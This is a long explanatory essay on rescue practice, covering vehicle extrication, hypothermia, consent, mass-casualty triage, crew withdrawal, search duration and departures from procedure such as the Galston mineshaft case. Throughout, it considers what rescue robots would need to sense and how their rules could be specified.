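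So the method meant to protect the spine moved it about twice as far as letting people get out by themselves. The difference was slightly less than 2.7 mm, which the researchers had taken as the smallest difference likely to matter to a patient. The experiment refutes the claim that cutting the car away moves the spine least, but it can't show that climbing out is safe with a broken neck, because the volunteers were alert and uninjured.

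Nutbeam and colleagues then put the evidence to 60 experts in *A Delphi study of rescue and clinical subject matter experts* (2022), and the experts rejected "absolute movement minimisation" as a goal. The resulting guidance, *Extrication following a Motor Vehicle Collision* (2024), makes climbing out the first choice unless the person can't understand or follow instructions, or can't stand on at least one leg. Someone with neck pain can still climb out. A person who can't move their legs needs a rapid extrication with "gentle patient handling", meaning careful, purposeful help that keeps the rescue progressing.

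In *Extrication following a motor vehicle collision* (Nutbeam, Fenwick and colleagues, 2025), 92% of the 43 experts behind the guidance accepted that patients with neck or back pain could climb out of the vehicle. Only 74% accepted this for patients with signs of damage to the centre of the spinal cord, just above the 70% needed for agreement. The guidance also does little for people pinned by wreckage, who make up roughly one in eight trapped patients.

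NFCC changed the national fire guidance in February 2025 (*Extrication In Trauma Project* notice, 2025), and *Calls from or about people at risk* made a matching change for control rooms in April. That month NFCC also replaced a paragraph that its experts thought could mislead. The old paragraph called for extrication to be "medically led". In the new one, medical needs guide the rescue, but crews should get as far as they safely can before medical staff arrive.

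An engineer who built a rescue robot in 2015 from the best written procedures would have given it the old rule. Experienced firefighters would have recommended the same rule, probably with great confidence, because nobody at a crash can see how the casualty would have fared under another method. The new rule could also be wrong, since it rests on hospital records, studies of healthy volunteers and votes, and no trial has shown that it saves lives. Designers should record why each medical rule is in the robot's software, so that someone can find and change the rule when the reason no longer holds.

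### Smoke and cold

In a burning house, speed matters even more. Firefighters drag an unconscious adult along the floor, below the worst of the smoke, by the clothing or a strap under the arms. Pulling along the length of the body keeps the head and trunk roughly in line, but the crew accepts grazes, a hurt shoulder or some movement of the neck because another minute of smoke could be fatal. If the stairs are usable, crews usually prefer them to a ladder at the window, because lowering a limp person down a ladder is slow and a fall could kill both the casualty and the firefighter. If fire has cut off the stairs, the crew may shut the bedroom door and wait at the window for the ladder. This choice depends on the smoke, the door and how soon the ladder will arrive, and there is no medical threshold for making it.

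Once a person's core temperature falls below about 30°C, however, rough movement can send the heart into ventricular fibrillation, an uncoordinated quivering that pumps no blood. *On-Site Medical Management of Avalanche Victims* therefore advises rescuers to move a cold, unconscious person gently and keep them horizontal. In 2008, Alison Hume went into cardiac arrest as rescuers brought her out of a mineshaft at Galston in Scotland, where she had lain injured and cold for hours.

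The body's core can also keep cooling after rescue, because it continues to lose heat to colder parts of the body. *Accidental hypothermia*, a review for mountain doctors, reports a further fall of about 0.5 to 1°C in experiments, so someone found at 30.5°C could drop below 30°C on the stretcher. Fear of this effect helped produce another firm rule, that rescuers should not actively warm patients before they reach hospital. *Is prehospital use of active external warming dangerous for patients* (Mydske and Thomassen, 2020) describes this rule as traditional. The avalanche review now calls external heat mandatory for every victim who isn't moving, with heat packs on the chest but not against bare skin.

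These rules can conflict. A driver who can stand should normally climb out of the car, but one who has spent a midwinter night in it, stopped shivering and become confused should stay flat. In principle, rescuers could use a temperature threshold, but a reliable core reading needs a probe inside the body. Without a probe, they go by whether the person is shivering and how alert they are.

### Asking the person

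An adult in England who has the mental capacity to decide may refuse medical treatment, even if they will die without it. Capacity means being able to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to weigh it, and communicate a choice. Pain, shock, cold and sedatives can temporarily take that ability away. If the person can't decide, clinicians act in their best interests, and American law similarly presumes consent to emergency treatment when a patient can't give it. The statute discussed earlier, which permits breaking down a door without the owner's consent, doesn't mention operating on an unwilling person.

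A trapped woman who refuses to have her arm amputated hasn't refused rescue. The crew can keep digging, treat her pain, explain how long it may take to free her without amputation, and ask again if things change. If the ceiling starts to move, the commander may have to withdraw the crew, and they should tell her so plainly. They still don't have her consent to amputate, even when they are in danger themselves.

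When the trapped person is a child, rescuers look for a parent to give consent, but they don't let the child die while they search. After the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, a Swiss team amputated the arm of a 16-year-old boy who had been trapped for 55 hours. *A T2 Translational Science Modified Delphi Study* describes how the team considered alternatives, involved the father in obtaining consent and arranged psychological support. In England, a 16-year-old could legally consent for himself. The experts in that study agreed that teams should photograph a trapped limb and use the picture when they discuss amputation, which could help a parent outside the rubble understand the choice.

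Some people can't take part in the decision. The woman under the slabs was too confused to follow an explanation, and no relatives were there, so the three doctors' agreement had to replace her consent. Two publications that Macintyre and colleagues reviewed recommend that two doctors document the need to amputate when the person is unconscious. But someone who doesn't seem to respond may still be conscious. They may be deaf, speak another language, have a mouth full of dust or be shouting under the noise of a saw. Rescuers can stop the tools and ask for a tap or a squeeze of the hand before deciding that the person can't answer.

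Talking to the person matters even when there is nothing to decide. People interviewed for the EXIT project valued having one rescuer stay with them, use their name and explain each step. There is little evidence on how this affects recovery, and *Trapped and traumatised* (Dixon, Hole and colleagues, 2026) describes the psychological effects of entrapment as poorly characterised.

### What a robot would have to sense

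The easiest of these rescues to give a robot is probably talking a driver through climbing out of the car, without touching them. The conditions for climbing out are few and mostly observable, and the experts behind the British guidance all agreed that bystanders could eventually use the same checklist from an app or over the telephone. A robot with a speaker could ask the driver to open the door, put one foot on the ground and stand. It would still need to recognise when an answer made no sense or the driver had misunderstood.

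Touch is much harder to specify, and limits from industry don't transfer well. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for factory robots that work beside people, suggests limits for steady contact of about 140 newtons on the chest and 65 newtons on the face. It was written to protect healthy workers from painful contact, not people with broken ribs. Dragging an 80 kg adult across a floor takes roughly 400 newtons if the friction coefficient is 0.5. A harness can spread that load safely enough for most people, but the robot must first confirm that the person is free to move.

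A gentle test pull won't show whether a person is trapped, because at 100 newtons friction keeps even a free person from moving. As the robot pulls harder, a free person starts to slide, while a trapped limb takes whatever force exceeds the friction. If friction were known to be 400 newtons, the robot could stop at 450 and put only about 50 on the limb. But the coefficient of friction might be anywhere from 0.3 on a smooth floor to 0.7 on a rough one, so a free person could start to slide anywhere between 235 and 550 newtons. A robot that pulled up to 550 newtons on the smooth floor could put more than 300 on a trapped ankle, like hanging a 30 kg weight from it.

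A robot would do better to check the limbs before pulling a person free, first by camera and then by touch. An 80 kg adult's arm weighs about 4 kg, so a lift of 50 newtons should raise it. If the arm doesn't rise, something may be pinning it, the joint may be stiff, or the person may be resisting. The robot should stop in all three cases. It should also stop if the shoulders move but the feet don't, or if the person cries out. These rules are checkable, but the force limits would need testing on realistic dummies and would have to be lower for children and frail people.

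A still body may also be alive. In 1999 Anna Bågenholm, a Swedish doctor trapped under ice in Norway, cooled to 13.7°C and her heart stopped, yet she survived and returned to work. Even a perfect breathing sensor would have detected nothing from her while her heart was stopped. Weaker signs of life are also easy to miss. A thermal camera can miss someone whose skin is as cold as the rubble, and if a person takes one brief breath every 15 seconds, a ten-second listening check has a one-in-three chance of missing it. The robot should therefore report "no signs of life detected", never "dead", and handle every body as if the person could still be hurt.

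The University of Queensland's *Paramedic cockroaches* (2026) describes an attempt to use insects to treat people as well as find them. Researchers fitted giant burrowing cockroaches with electronics that let an operator steer them, and with either a camera or a small injector that the operator triggers remotely. The insects delivered the injection in 95% of trials when they started within 15 cm of the target, and in 72% when they also had to find their way there. If the injection worked equally well in both tests, the insects reached a usable position about 76% of the time in the second, so navigation caused most of the failures. A demonstration video shows an injection into raw pork belly.

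That is still far from treating a person under rubble. Swarms of insects with different jobs are a long-term vision, and the researchers intend people to keep making the critical medical decisions. Those people would need to know the patient's weight and allergies and whether the patient agrees to the injection, and a camera on an insect can't establish any of these. An injector that small might carry a painkiller, but not the litre of fluid an hour that INSARAG recommends giving before anyone lifts the slab.

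## Leaving people behind: triage, withdrawal and the end of a search

A crew can't help anyone else while it spends three hours freeing one person. When there are more casualties than rescuers, a building is about to fall, or days have passed without a sound from the rubble, rescuers may have to leave behind people who could still be alive. Emergency services have written out the rules for triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency, almost completely, but have written much less about when to pull a crew out or end a search.

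### Sorting casualties

START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which dates from the 1980s, is one of the most widely used triage methods. It aims to find conditions that can kill within an hour without treatment, according to *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* (Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues, 2022). A responder spends less than a minute on each casualty.

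1. Call out to everyone who can walk and send them to one place. They get a green tag, for minor injuries.
2. Go to the nearest person still lying there. If they aren't breathing, open the airway. Anyone who then starts to breathe gets a red tag, for immediate treatment, and anyone who doesn't gets a black one.
3. Count the breaths. More than 30 a minute means red.
4. Press a fingernail and let go. If the colour takes more than two seconds to return, blood is circulating poorly and the tag is red. A modified version uses the pulse at the wrist instead.
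5. Ask for something simple, such as a squeeze of the hand. A person who can't do it gets a red tag. One who can gets yellow, for treatment that can wait.

Each step is close to a checkable rule, and a robot with good enough sensors could follow all five. The second step contains the hardest moral choice. The black tag covers the dead and the "expectant", who are still alive but whom responders expect to die. On an ordinary call, a paramedic would try to resuscitate someone who had just stopped breathing, but a responder using START moves on because resuscitation would take time from someone with a better chance of survival.

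SALT, a later American method, has a separate grey tag for "expectant" casualties, those the responder judges unlikely to survive with the resources available. A person with the same injury can therefore be given a red tag when ten ambulances are waiting and a grey tag when there are two.

The numerical cut-offs are also choices. *Major incident triage and the implementation of a new triage tool* (Vassallo, Smith and Wallis, 2017) proposed raising the upper breathing limit in a British tool to 24 breaths a minute to make the tool easier to apply. A casualty taking 26 breaths a minute would be urgent under that tool but would pass the breathing test in START.

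An NHS England working group developed Ten Second Triage for police, firefighters and ambulance crews. It requires no measurements. The responder checks whether the person is walking, bleeding severely, talking and breathing, looks for penetrating wounds to the trunk, and treats severe bleeding or a blocked airway on the spot. British inquests had raised the concern that older tools led responders to declare people dead because they weren't breathing. Responders using the new tool label such a person "not breathing", so clinicians can still decide whether to attempt resuscitation.

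*The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the tool on 37 simulated casualties with 55 responders from the three services. The responders put 80.3% of casualties in the right category, rated 13.1% as too urgent (over-triage) and rated 6.2% as not urgent enough (under-triage). An older NHS tool was about as accurate but much slower. With the older tool alone, the last casualty who needed a tourniquet or similar treatment waited 1,377 seconds, compared with 158 to 416 seconds in the runs with the new one. However, the older tool was used alone in only one run, which came first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

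The "ten seconds" per casualty is the rate for a whole team. In the five runs with ten responders each, the team took an average of 384 seconds to deal with all 37 casualties. With ten people working at once, that is about 104 seconds of responder time per casualty, including walking and treatment. A single robot working at that pace would need more than an hour to deal with all 37.

Measured triage accuracy varies widely between studies. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* (Bazyar, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2022) cites a pooled estimate for the START system of 73% correct, 14% over-triage and 10% under-triage, from studies in which accuracy ranged from 27% to 99%. When responders used START on 148 people after a Californian train crash, they over-triaged 53% and under-triaged only 2%. Under-triage was the problem in the London bombings of 2005, where the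 top category in each of three triage systems identified only half of the critically injured, according to a study that Wisnesky and colleagues summarise.

Published error rates don't all use the same denominator. Park and colleagues give under-triage as a share of all casualties, while *Paediatric major incident triage* gives the share of urgent cases that a tool missed. If ten of 100 casualties are urgent and a responder misses five, under-triage is 5% by the first measure and 50% by the second. A specification that requires "under-triage below 10%" has to state which denominator applies.

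The paediatric study also shows a trade-off between missing urgent children and wrongly flagging others as urgent, so the choice of tool affects which error is more common. A British military tool missed 24% of the urgent children, but 67% of those it flagged as urgent were not. JumpSTART, the children's version of START, missed 65% of the urgent children, and 33% of those it flagged were not urgent. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a German guideline update (Suda, Franke and colleagues, 2025), concludes that no triage algorithm is demonstrably superior in all aspects.

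A machine might avoid the errors people make when they misapply the steps, but the steps miss many patients even when applied correctly. Jerome, Savage and Pietrosanu (2025), in *The Use of the Shock Index to Classify Patients*, tested a simple ratio of heart rate to blood pressure on Canadian trauma records. The ratio identified only 53% of the patients who had needed urgent life-saving treatment, and START had done worse on the same registry. Most of those patients came from ordinary accidents, where hospitals had the resources to treat everyone, so the figure may not be exactly the same in a disaster.

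People also still disagree about when to apply the steps, so a robot could follow START perfectly at an incident where it shouldn't be used. If three paramedics are treating four casualties, a black tag is probably wrong for someone who has just stopped breathing. Crowd crushes are also difficult, because a person who stops breathing under pressure may recover if help comes quickly. After a lightning strike, doctors reverse the usual order and first treat those who look dead, since their hearts may restart with help, while the others will usually live.

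Suda and colleagues describe the move away from individual care as a major burden on staff, who have to walk past people they would normally treat. A machine doesn't have that burden, and it could also recheck the people responders had passed by. This would be a good use for the contactless sensors that teams have built for the Triage Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

### Pulling crews out

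A withdrawal order has to reach people who are working in noise and smoke and may not want to leave. British fire crews signal it with repeated short whistle blasts. At international collapse sites, three short blasts mean leave, and one long blast means stop work and keep quiet, usually so that searchers can listen for survivors. A robot that mistook the long blast for the order to leave would make noise driving out while its crew needed silence.

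Some reasons to withdraw are easy to measure, such as the pressure left in an air cylinder or the tilt of a wall. For gas in a mine, a single limit on the meter isn't an adequate rule. Methane can explode when it makes up between about 5% and 15% of the air. At 40% it won't explode, but it may once fresh air dilutes it, so a falling reading can mean that the danger is growing.

More people have the authority to stop work than to restart it. In American practice, an incident safety officer can halt an operation that puts crews in imminent danger without first asking the incident commander. Firefighters can also leave on their own judgement if they are about to be hurt, but the commander decides whether to send people back in.

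This order is especially hard to give when colleagues are still inside. On 3 December 1999, a fire started in a disused cold-storage warehouse in Worcester, Massachusetts, a six-storey building with a confusing layout and almost no windows. Firefighters had heard that homeless people lived there and went in to look for them, but the couple who had accidentally started the fire had left before the crews arrived. Two firefighters got lost in the smoke and radioed that they were running out of air. Four of those who went to find them disappeared too. District Chief Michael McNamee then stood in the doorway and stopped anyone else from entering. He told firefighters who wanted to keep searching that they had already lost six and weren't going to lose any more. All six missing firefighters died.

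McNamee had no proof that the six were dead when he closed the door. He knew that they had very little air, that conditions were getting worse, and that four of them had been lost while searching for the others. A fire service could cover part of this decision with a rule, such as forbidding further entry once a missing firefighter's air must have run out. But an officer who could hear a colleague's alarm just inside the door would break that rule, and most people would want them to.

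None of the risk rules for entering a burning building sets a limit on how many rescuers a service may lose while searching for its own members. McNamee had to judge whether the next crew would come back, and he had to block the door himself because the firefighters in front of him were willing to accept the risk. No one would have to block the door to stop a robot, which is an advantage if the order to stop is right but a danger if it is wrong.

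An explosion at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand on 19 November 2010 left 29 men underground, while two others walked out. The rescue teams never went in. They waited at the entrance because they didn't know what gases filled the mine or whether something inside was still burning.

Four days later, the army sent a bomb-disposal robot into the access tunnel, which was more than two kilometres long. It stopped after about 550 metres when water got into its electronics. Another robot went further and sent back pictures of a miner's helmet with its lamp still lit. The helmet belonged to one of the two men who had escaped. Anyone watching could reasonably have taken the lamp as a sign that someone was nearby, so rescuers need to check apparent signs of life in a robot's pictures as much as they check a lack of them.

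The mine exploded again on 24 November, and the police told the families that nobody could have survived. A royal commission reported in 2012 that the men had probably died in the first explosion or soon after. It also criticised the police for leaving important decisions to officials in Wellington who had no mining expertise.

Some people argued afterwards that the teams should have gone in during the first hours, because the explosion would have burned off the methane and made the mine briefly safe. A crew that entered on the first night could have been out days before the second explosion, but nobody at the entrance could have known that. The danger to rescuers was also real. In 2007, three people had died at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah while digging towards six trapped miners.

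A robot's rule for withdrawal should differ from the crew's. If the robot is beside a trapped person when the crew has to leave, it can stay, keep a light on, relay the person's voice to the surface and report their breathing. Withdrawing it would abandon the person without making anyone safer. But a robot with ordinary electric motors can ignite methane, and one parked in the only passage can stop the crew from returning. Whether it should stay therefore depends on the gas, the passage and the person, and the designers need to work out those exceptions before anyone gives the signal to withdraw.

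### How long to keep looking

Under the international INSARAG guidelines, rescue teams searching collapsed buildings give priority to those where they know someone is alive, then to those where someone may be alive, and leave those that hold only the dead until last. The government of the affected country decides when the rescue ends, and the guidelines don't set a time limit in hours.

Searches at sea rely more on mathematics. Under IAMSAR, the international manual for air and sea rescue, coordinators must continue until all reasonable hope has passed. Planners calculate a search's chance of success by multiplying the chance that the person is in the area by the chance that the search would detect them there. If a man is 80% likely to be in an area and a search would have a 75% chance of detecting him there, it has a 60% chance of finding him.

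Before the search, there was a 20% chance that he was in the area and the searchers would miss him, and a 20% chance that he was elsewhere. If the search finds nothing, only these two possibilities remain, and they are equally likely, so the chance that he is in the area falls from 80% to 50%. A second failed search would reduce it to 20%. The planner should move to other areas long before anyone can be sure that this one is empty.

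Coast guards combine these figures with an estimate of how long the person could stay alive. The US Coast Guard's software uses water temperature, clothing and body size to calculate how fast the body will cool. Survival researchers Frank Golden and Michael Tipton give simpler guidance with a large margin for error. They estimate that about half of normally clothed people in water at 10°C will die within two hours, but they recommend searching for 12 hours. At 15°C, they estimate six hours and recommend searching for 18.

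No comparable table exists for a collapsed building, because survival depends on injuries, air and water that nobody outside can see, so people use a rule of thumb. Two powerful earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026, and two days later WPLG's *Rescue crews race 72-hour window as earthquake victims remain trapped* (2026) reported that experts had warned rescuers had 72 hours to save those still missing.

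The 72-hour figure is a rough summary of earlier disasters, in which neighbours and local crews dug out most of the survivors within the first day or two. A trapped person's chances don't suddenly drop after 72 hours. Someone with a crushed chest may die in minutes, while an uninjured person with air and a little water may live for more than a week. The figure can also seem more accurate than it is, because crews who stop looking after three days won't find anyone on the fourth.

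Crews in Venezuela kept searching after the 72 hours ran out on 27 June. Two days later, CBS News' *Survivors of Venezuela earthquakes pulled from rubble* (2026) described rescuers still searching, some with their hands, while tens of thousands of people were presumed missing. The earthquakes killed thousands, according to CBS News' *Devastation, agony and hope* (2026). To work out how many lives the extra days saved, researchers would need to know when crews found each survivor and how many hours they searched without finding anyone.

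In earlier disasters, rescuers found people alive days or weeks later. Crews were still finding survivors more than ten days after the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye. In Bangladesh, Reshma Begum survived for over two weeks under the Rana Plaza garment factory, which collapsed in April 2013. Workers had already begun clearing the rubble with heavy machinery when someone heard her banging. In May 2013, divers sent to recover bodies from a tugboat that had sunk off Nigeria found the cook, Harrison Okene, alive in an air pocket after about 60 hours.

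People remember these cases because they are rare. They don't show that every search should last two weeks, since the same crews might save more people elsewhere. But the people who found Begum and Okene alive no longer expected survivors. A robot in the recovery phase, when the search is for the dead, should therefore still stop if it detects knocking.

A sign of life from a specific spot is a much better reason to keep searching than the hours left in a survival window. On 11 November 2026, a three-storey apartment building in Brooklyn collapsed while workers were digging on the site next door. FireRescue1's *‘We’re not going to stop’* (2026) reports that rescuers heard a voice and got an alert from a search dog, then dug survivors out. Firehouse's *Cries for Help Kept Rescuers Digging at Brooklyn Building Collapse Site* (2026) adds that dogs helped the crews for days.

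The voice and the dog together were stronger evidence than either would have been alone. Voices and scents can both carry through rubble from somewhere else, but they are unlikely to lead rescuers to the same wrong spot. Eight people died in the collapse and 18 were injured, four of them firefighters, according to ABC News' *Survivors of the deadly Brooklyn building collapse recall shock, terror and grief* (2026). The people whom crews pulled out alive included Fatoumata Bah, a pregnant woman whose two roommates were killed.

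"Keep digging while there is a voice" is an inadequate rule for a robot because a trapped person may fall silent and still need help. After part of a 12-storey apartment block collapsed at Surfside, Florida, on 24 June 2021, crews heard a woman in the rubble for several hours. Then she fell silent, and they didn't reach her in time. A robot whose rule depended only on what it could hear at that moment could have left when she most needed help. The robot has to keep a record that someone was there and treat the silence as a possible emergency.

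### Families, the dead and the crews

Rescuers at Surfside found nobody alive after the first day, but they kept searching for survivors for two weeks. On 4 July, the authorities demolished the part of the building still standing, because it endangered the crews and had kept them away from some of the rubble. On 7 July, with that area open to searchers, officials announced the change from rescue to recovery.

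They explained that the floors had fallen flat on top of one another and left no voids where someone could survive, and that dogs, microphones and cameras had found no sign of life. Nobody could have lived for so long in those conditions without air, food and water. Instead of relying on a 72-hour rule, they gave reasons that were specific to the building, and an outsider could check most of them.

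Officials told the families before they told the public. The maritime manual similarly recommends that coordinators normally give relatives at least a day's notice before they suspend a search. That gives a family one more day of hope, and some time to accept that the search can't go on indefinitely. The rule has no effect on the missing person's chances, so a designer looking only for ways to save lives would leave it out.

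At Pike River, the families' experience was much worse. On the afternoon of the second explosion, the mine's chief executive began a meeting with them by describing preparations for a rescue. Relatives started to cheer, then learned that there had been another explosion and that the men were dead. Everything they heard may have been correct, but it was cruel to describe the rescue preparations before telling them about the deaths.

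The end of the rescue also left open whether anyone should go into the mine. The mine's later owner decided in 2014 that even the access tunnel was too dangerous to re-enter, but many families wanted the men's bodies and evidence of what had caused the explosion. In 2017, the public saw footage of rescue staff and a robot working in the tunnel in early 2011, and some relatives concluded that officials had exaggerated the danger. A new government set up an agency to re-enter the tunnel. Its workers entered in 2019 and in 2021 reached the rockfall blocking the way to the main workings.

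That project cost about NZ$50 million and could not save anyone. Its critics thought that no body was worth the risk to another worker. The families argued that the state owed them an explanation as well as a burial, and that they had good reason to want proof because they had once received false hope. Neither side's argument fits a formula that compares rescuers' deaths with survivors' lives. Police cameras in boreholes eventually photographed the remains of at least two men deep in the mine, and the workings are still closed.

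Crews also feel an obligation to the dead. In Worcester, firefighters spent eight days searching the ruins for their six colleagues. At Surfside, the recovery continued for more than two weeks after the announcement, and the authorities eventually identified all 98 victims. A robot scored only on finding living people would have gained nothing by staying at either site or by steering around a body on its way to the next void.

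A robot could still do some dangerous recovery work, since it is hard to justify risking a crew for someone who is certainly dead. The service would need to decide how the robot may touch a body and when a person should take over. The service should ask families about this, because some may prefer a slower recovery by hand.

### What a robot's silence is worth

A robot that reports "no sign of life" may have searched an empty void or missed someone. Suppose robots search 200 voids, 20 of which contain a living person, and one pass misses 30% of the living. The first pass finds 14 people and misses six. If each further pass independently had the same chance of finding each remaining person, three passes in total would leave about 0.5 people unfound on average.

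The misses are unlikely to be independent, though. If a sensor misses a cold, unconscious person who is barely breathing, it may miss them on every pass. Suppose two of the 20 people give off nothing the robot can detect, and the first pass also misses four of the other 18 by chance. The miss rate is still 30%, but after three passes an average of 2.2 people are still unfound, and further passes would never find the two. All these figures are invented, but they show why a commander can't use a manufacturer's miss rate for a single pass to judge how much to trust the third.

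Searching again with a different method would help more than repeating the same search. A dog can smell someone who makes no sound, and a microphone can pick up tapping from a person whose scent isn't reaching the surface. Even then, the miss rate must come from tests that included people who were still, cold and covered in dust. A rate measured on healthy volunteers breathing normally in a clean void would make the robot look far more reliable than it is.

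A negative report can still justify some decisions. If rescuers can hear a voice in the next building, they should go there and leave the silent void for later, because the choice is easy to reverse and delay could kill the person they can hear. The robot could change the search order itself, provided it also schedules a return. It should not be able to mark a void as finished, or start heavy machinery that would crush anyone it had missed. A person should make those decisions after considering the building, the other searches and how long someone could have survived there.

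Danger to the crew is a separate reason for leaving, and the records should list it separately. If a ceiling is about to fall, the commander may have to withdraw people even though the robot detects breathing. If the robot has detected no one, the commander may be tempted to give that as the reason, since it is easier to say. The family would then believe the robot had established that their relative was dead, when the crew had left to save their own lives. To give an honest account, the commander needs the robot's report to list which sensors it used and when, and which parts of the rubble it never reached.

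## When the written procedure has to give way

Sometimes a crew is ready to attempt a rescue and a commander stops it because a written rule forbids it. This happened in Galston, Scotland, in 2008, during the effort to save Alison Hume, whose heart stopped as rescuers brought her up from a mineshaft. UK fire services later gave commanders explicit permission to depart from procedure in exceptional cases, then removed that permission from the national guidance in October 2025. Designers of rescue robots face a similar choice when they decide whether a rule should allow exceptions.

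### Five hours at a mineshaft

Hume, a 44-year-old lawyer, was walking home across a field around midnight on 25 July when she fell 14 metres down the shaft of an abandoned coal mine. The ground over the shaft had only recently given way, and nobody nearby knew about the hole. Her daughter heard screaming, found her and called 999 at 02:13. Sheriff Desmond Leslie's *Fatal Accident Inquiry* (2011) established what happened next.

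| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:28 | Two fire engines arrive, and a paramedic at about the same time |
| 02:51 | A heavy rescue vehicle brings the number of firefighters to 18 |
| 03:16 | Firefighter Alexander Dunn goes down in a harness with blankets and oxygen |
| 03:25 | A second commander takes over and agrees that the paramedic should go down too |
| About 03:30 | The police call out their mountain rescue team |
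| 04:03 | A third commander takes over and stops the descent |
| 04:57 | A fourth commander takes over and keeps to that decision |
| 05:50 | The whole police team has reached the site |
| 06:21 | A police rescuer goes down with a stretcher |
| 07:42 | Hume reaches the surface, in cardiac arrest |

Dunn found Hume conscious but incoherent, lying in water. He had gone down using the service's "safe working at height" kit, a set of ropes and pulleys with a harness. His training with it had covered both raising and lowering people. The fire vehicles carried six of these kits and two types of stretcher. The paramedic was willing to join him and thought Hume's survival depended on speed.

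Group Commander Paul Stewart had come to Galston to deal with the media, but he took command when he heard that the paramedic was about to descend. Firefighters in harnesses were already standing by the shaft with a stretcher. Stewart had them and the paramedic take off their harnesses, and he moved everyone behind a cordon. Dunn stayed with Hume while Stewart waited for the police team, whose equipment was in Dumbarton and Glasgow.

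Stewart was applying two memos the service had issued four months earlier. The first barred crews from using the kit for rescues "until further notice" and required commanders to call in outside teams. The second, 13 days later, repeated that crews could not use the kit to rescue the public, but allowed them to use it to secure a casualty to prevent further injury or "the deterioration of existing circumstances".

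Leslie thought this sentence gave commanders some freedom to adapt the kit, since a woman growing colder in a wet shaft was plainly deteriorating. A cautious officer could read it more narrowly, because tying a rope to someone is different from lifting them out. So the rule already contained an exception, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it covered Hume's case.

John Bowman, who had drafted both memos, told the inquiry that he had warned a superior about the outside teams' response times. He had thought the policy "an accident waiting to happen". He also believed that the service had restricted the kit partly to save money, because firefighters with recognised rope rescue duties would have been due extra pay. The superior remembered no such conversation, but Bowman's evidence impressed Leslie. A commander applying the memo could not have known whether the restriction was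 meant to protect his crew or to save money.

Stewart had other reasons. The ground might collapse, the air at the bottom might be toxic, and the paramedic had no rope training. The fears about the ground and the air were sensible at 02:30. But by 04:03, Dunn had been breathing that air for three quarters of an hour, and firefighters had been working around the hole without any more ground falling in. Leslie found that Stewart and his successor barely consulted the people who had been there longest. Neither asked the Mines Rescue Service about the ground. A council official eventually contacted it, and its officer, who arrived minutes after Hume was brought up, judged the shaft stable.

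Stewart and an assistant chief officer also feared prosecution if a firefighter was hurt or killed. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, had assured police officers that it would not act against individuals for true acts of heroism, but the assistant chief thought firefighters had no equivalent protection. Leslie called the fear understandable, but concluded that the commanders had tried to eliminate risk when they should have weighed it against Hume's condition. Stewart told the inquiry the operation had been "a success"; he had followed policy, and no rescuer had been hurt.

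Leslie found that Hume's death might have been avoided, and a hospital consultant described her injuries as mostly survivable with the right treatment. The police team took 81 minutes from entering the shaft to bringing her out. If the firefighters had started soon after 04:00 and taken as long, she would have been out by about 05:30, two hours earlier than she was. But they might well have been slower. The police had a Land Rover that could cross the soft ground and provide a second anchor for the ropes, which the fire engines could not do, and the stretcher still snagged near the top. The firefighters had lowered a fit colleague, but that is weak evidence that a crew with one day's training on the kit could raise a badly injured woman.

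But Hume's core temperature had fallen to 24°C by the time she came out. Leslie's most persuasive criticism is that the commanders never treated the hours she had spent in the shaft as a danger in themselves, though he said simple arithmetic would have shown that they were. The memos had the same defect, since they specified whom commanders should call without accounting for how long those people would take.

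### A licence to depart from procedure

National guidance later gave commanders a way out of this position, called operational discretion. In the archived doctrine of the National Operational Guidance Programme, it applied in "rare or exceptional circumstances", when strictly following a procedure would be a barrier to resolving the incident or when no procedure dealt with the incident adequately. *Operational discretion*, a glossary entry from HMICFRS, the inspectorate for English fire services, uses the same definition.

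The doctrine listed outcomes that would justify departing from procedure: saving human life, taking decisive action to stop an incident escalating, and acting where inaction might lead other people to put themselves in danger. The last covers a father about to climb down after his child. The commander had to believe that the benefit justified the risk, depart no further than necessary, and return to procedure once the objective was achieved. Services also had to give commanders a way to record their reasons, in more detail for more serious incidents.

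London Fire Brigade treated every use of operational discretion as a key decision. The commander, or someone acting for them, had to fill in a form carried on every fire engine, giving the proposed action and the reasons for it, the benefits, the hazards, any extra precautions and an overall risk rating.

Hume's rescue would have met the condition about saving life. But the doctrine also described operational discretion as a response to situations that were "extremely unusual and not reasonably foreseeable". Nobody at Galston had dealt with a similar incident. Yet Ayrshire has about 4,000 recorded mine entries, and Leslie held that the service should have planned for a shaft collapse. A commander afraid of prosecution could have concluded that the incident was foreseeable and that operational discretion didn't apply.

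The London policy also acknowledged that the permission would be hard to use. It expected commanders to reach creative decisions by consciously comparing options, but accepted that they might not have time. It warned that working outside procedure would itself cause stress, and that commanders under such pressure might fall back on intuition or rules.

### The sinkhole and the flat fire

In *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021) tested whether incident commanders used operational discretion when the guidance allowed it. In late 2019, 43 commanders from 15 UK fire services, with an average of 23 years' service, each went through two simulated emergencies in a single day, a sinkhole and a fire. About half started with the sinkhole. Each simulation lasted about half an hour and included moving images of the scene, radio traffic,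 and people playing police officers, relatives and specialist advisers.

The sinkhole scenario closely resembled Galston. Five young children had fallen into a deep hole in a remote place, and the procedure was to bring in a specialist rope team. The researchers included cues for all three outcomes that justified departing from the procedure. A commander could use discretion by, for example, sending a firefighter down on equipment designed to lower people but not raise them, or by tying two ladders together.

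The other incident was a contained fire in a high-rise flat, with little risk to life or property. Under the procedure, the commander sets up a base two floors below and sends in two crews with hoses, one to fight the fire and the other to protect the first crew's way out. This takes at least six people. Some commanders sent in only one crew. The researchers counted this as using discretion, although nothing in the incident justified departing from the procedure.

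| | Followed procedure at the flat fire | Departed from it at the flat fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Departed from procedure at the sinkhole** | 5 | 5 |
| **Followed it at the sinkhole** | 15 | 18 |

Of the 43 commanders, 10 departed from procedure at the sinkhole, where the guidance allowed discretion, and 23 did so at the flat fire, where it did not. Five departed only at the sinkhole and 18 only at the flat fire. If commanders who departed from procedure once had been equally likely to do so at either incident, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 100 experiments.

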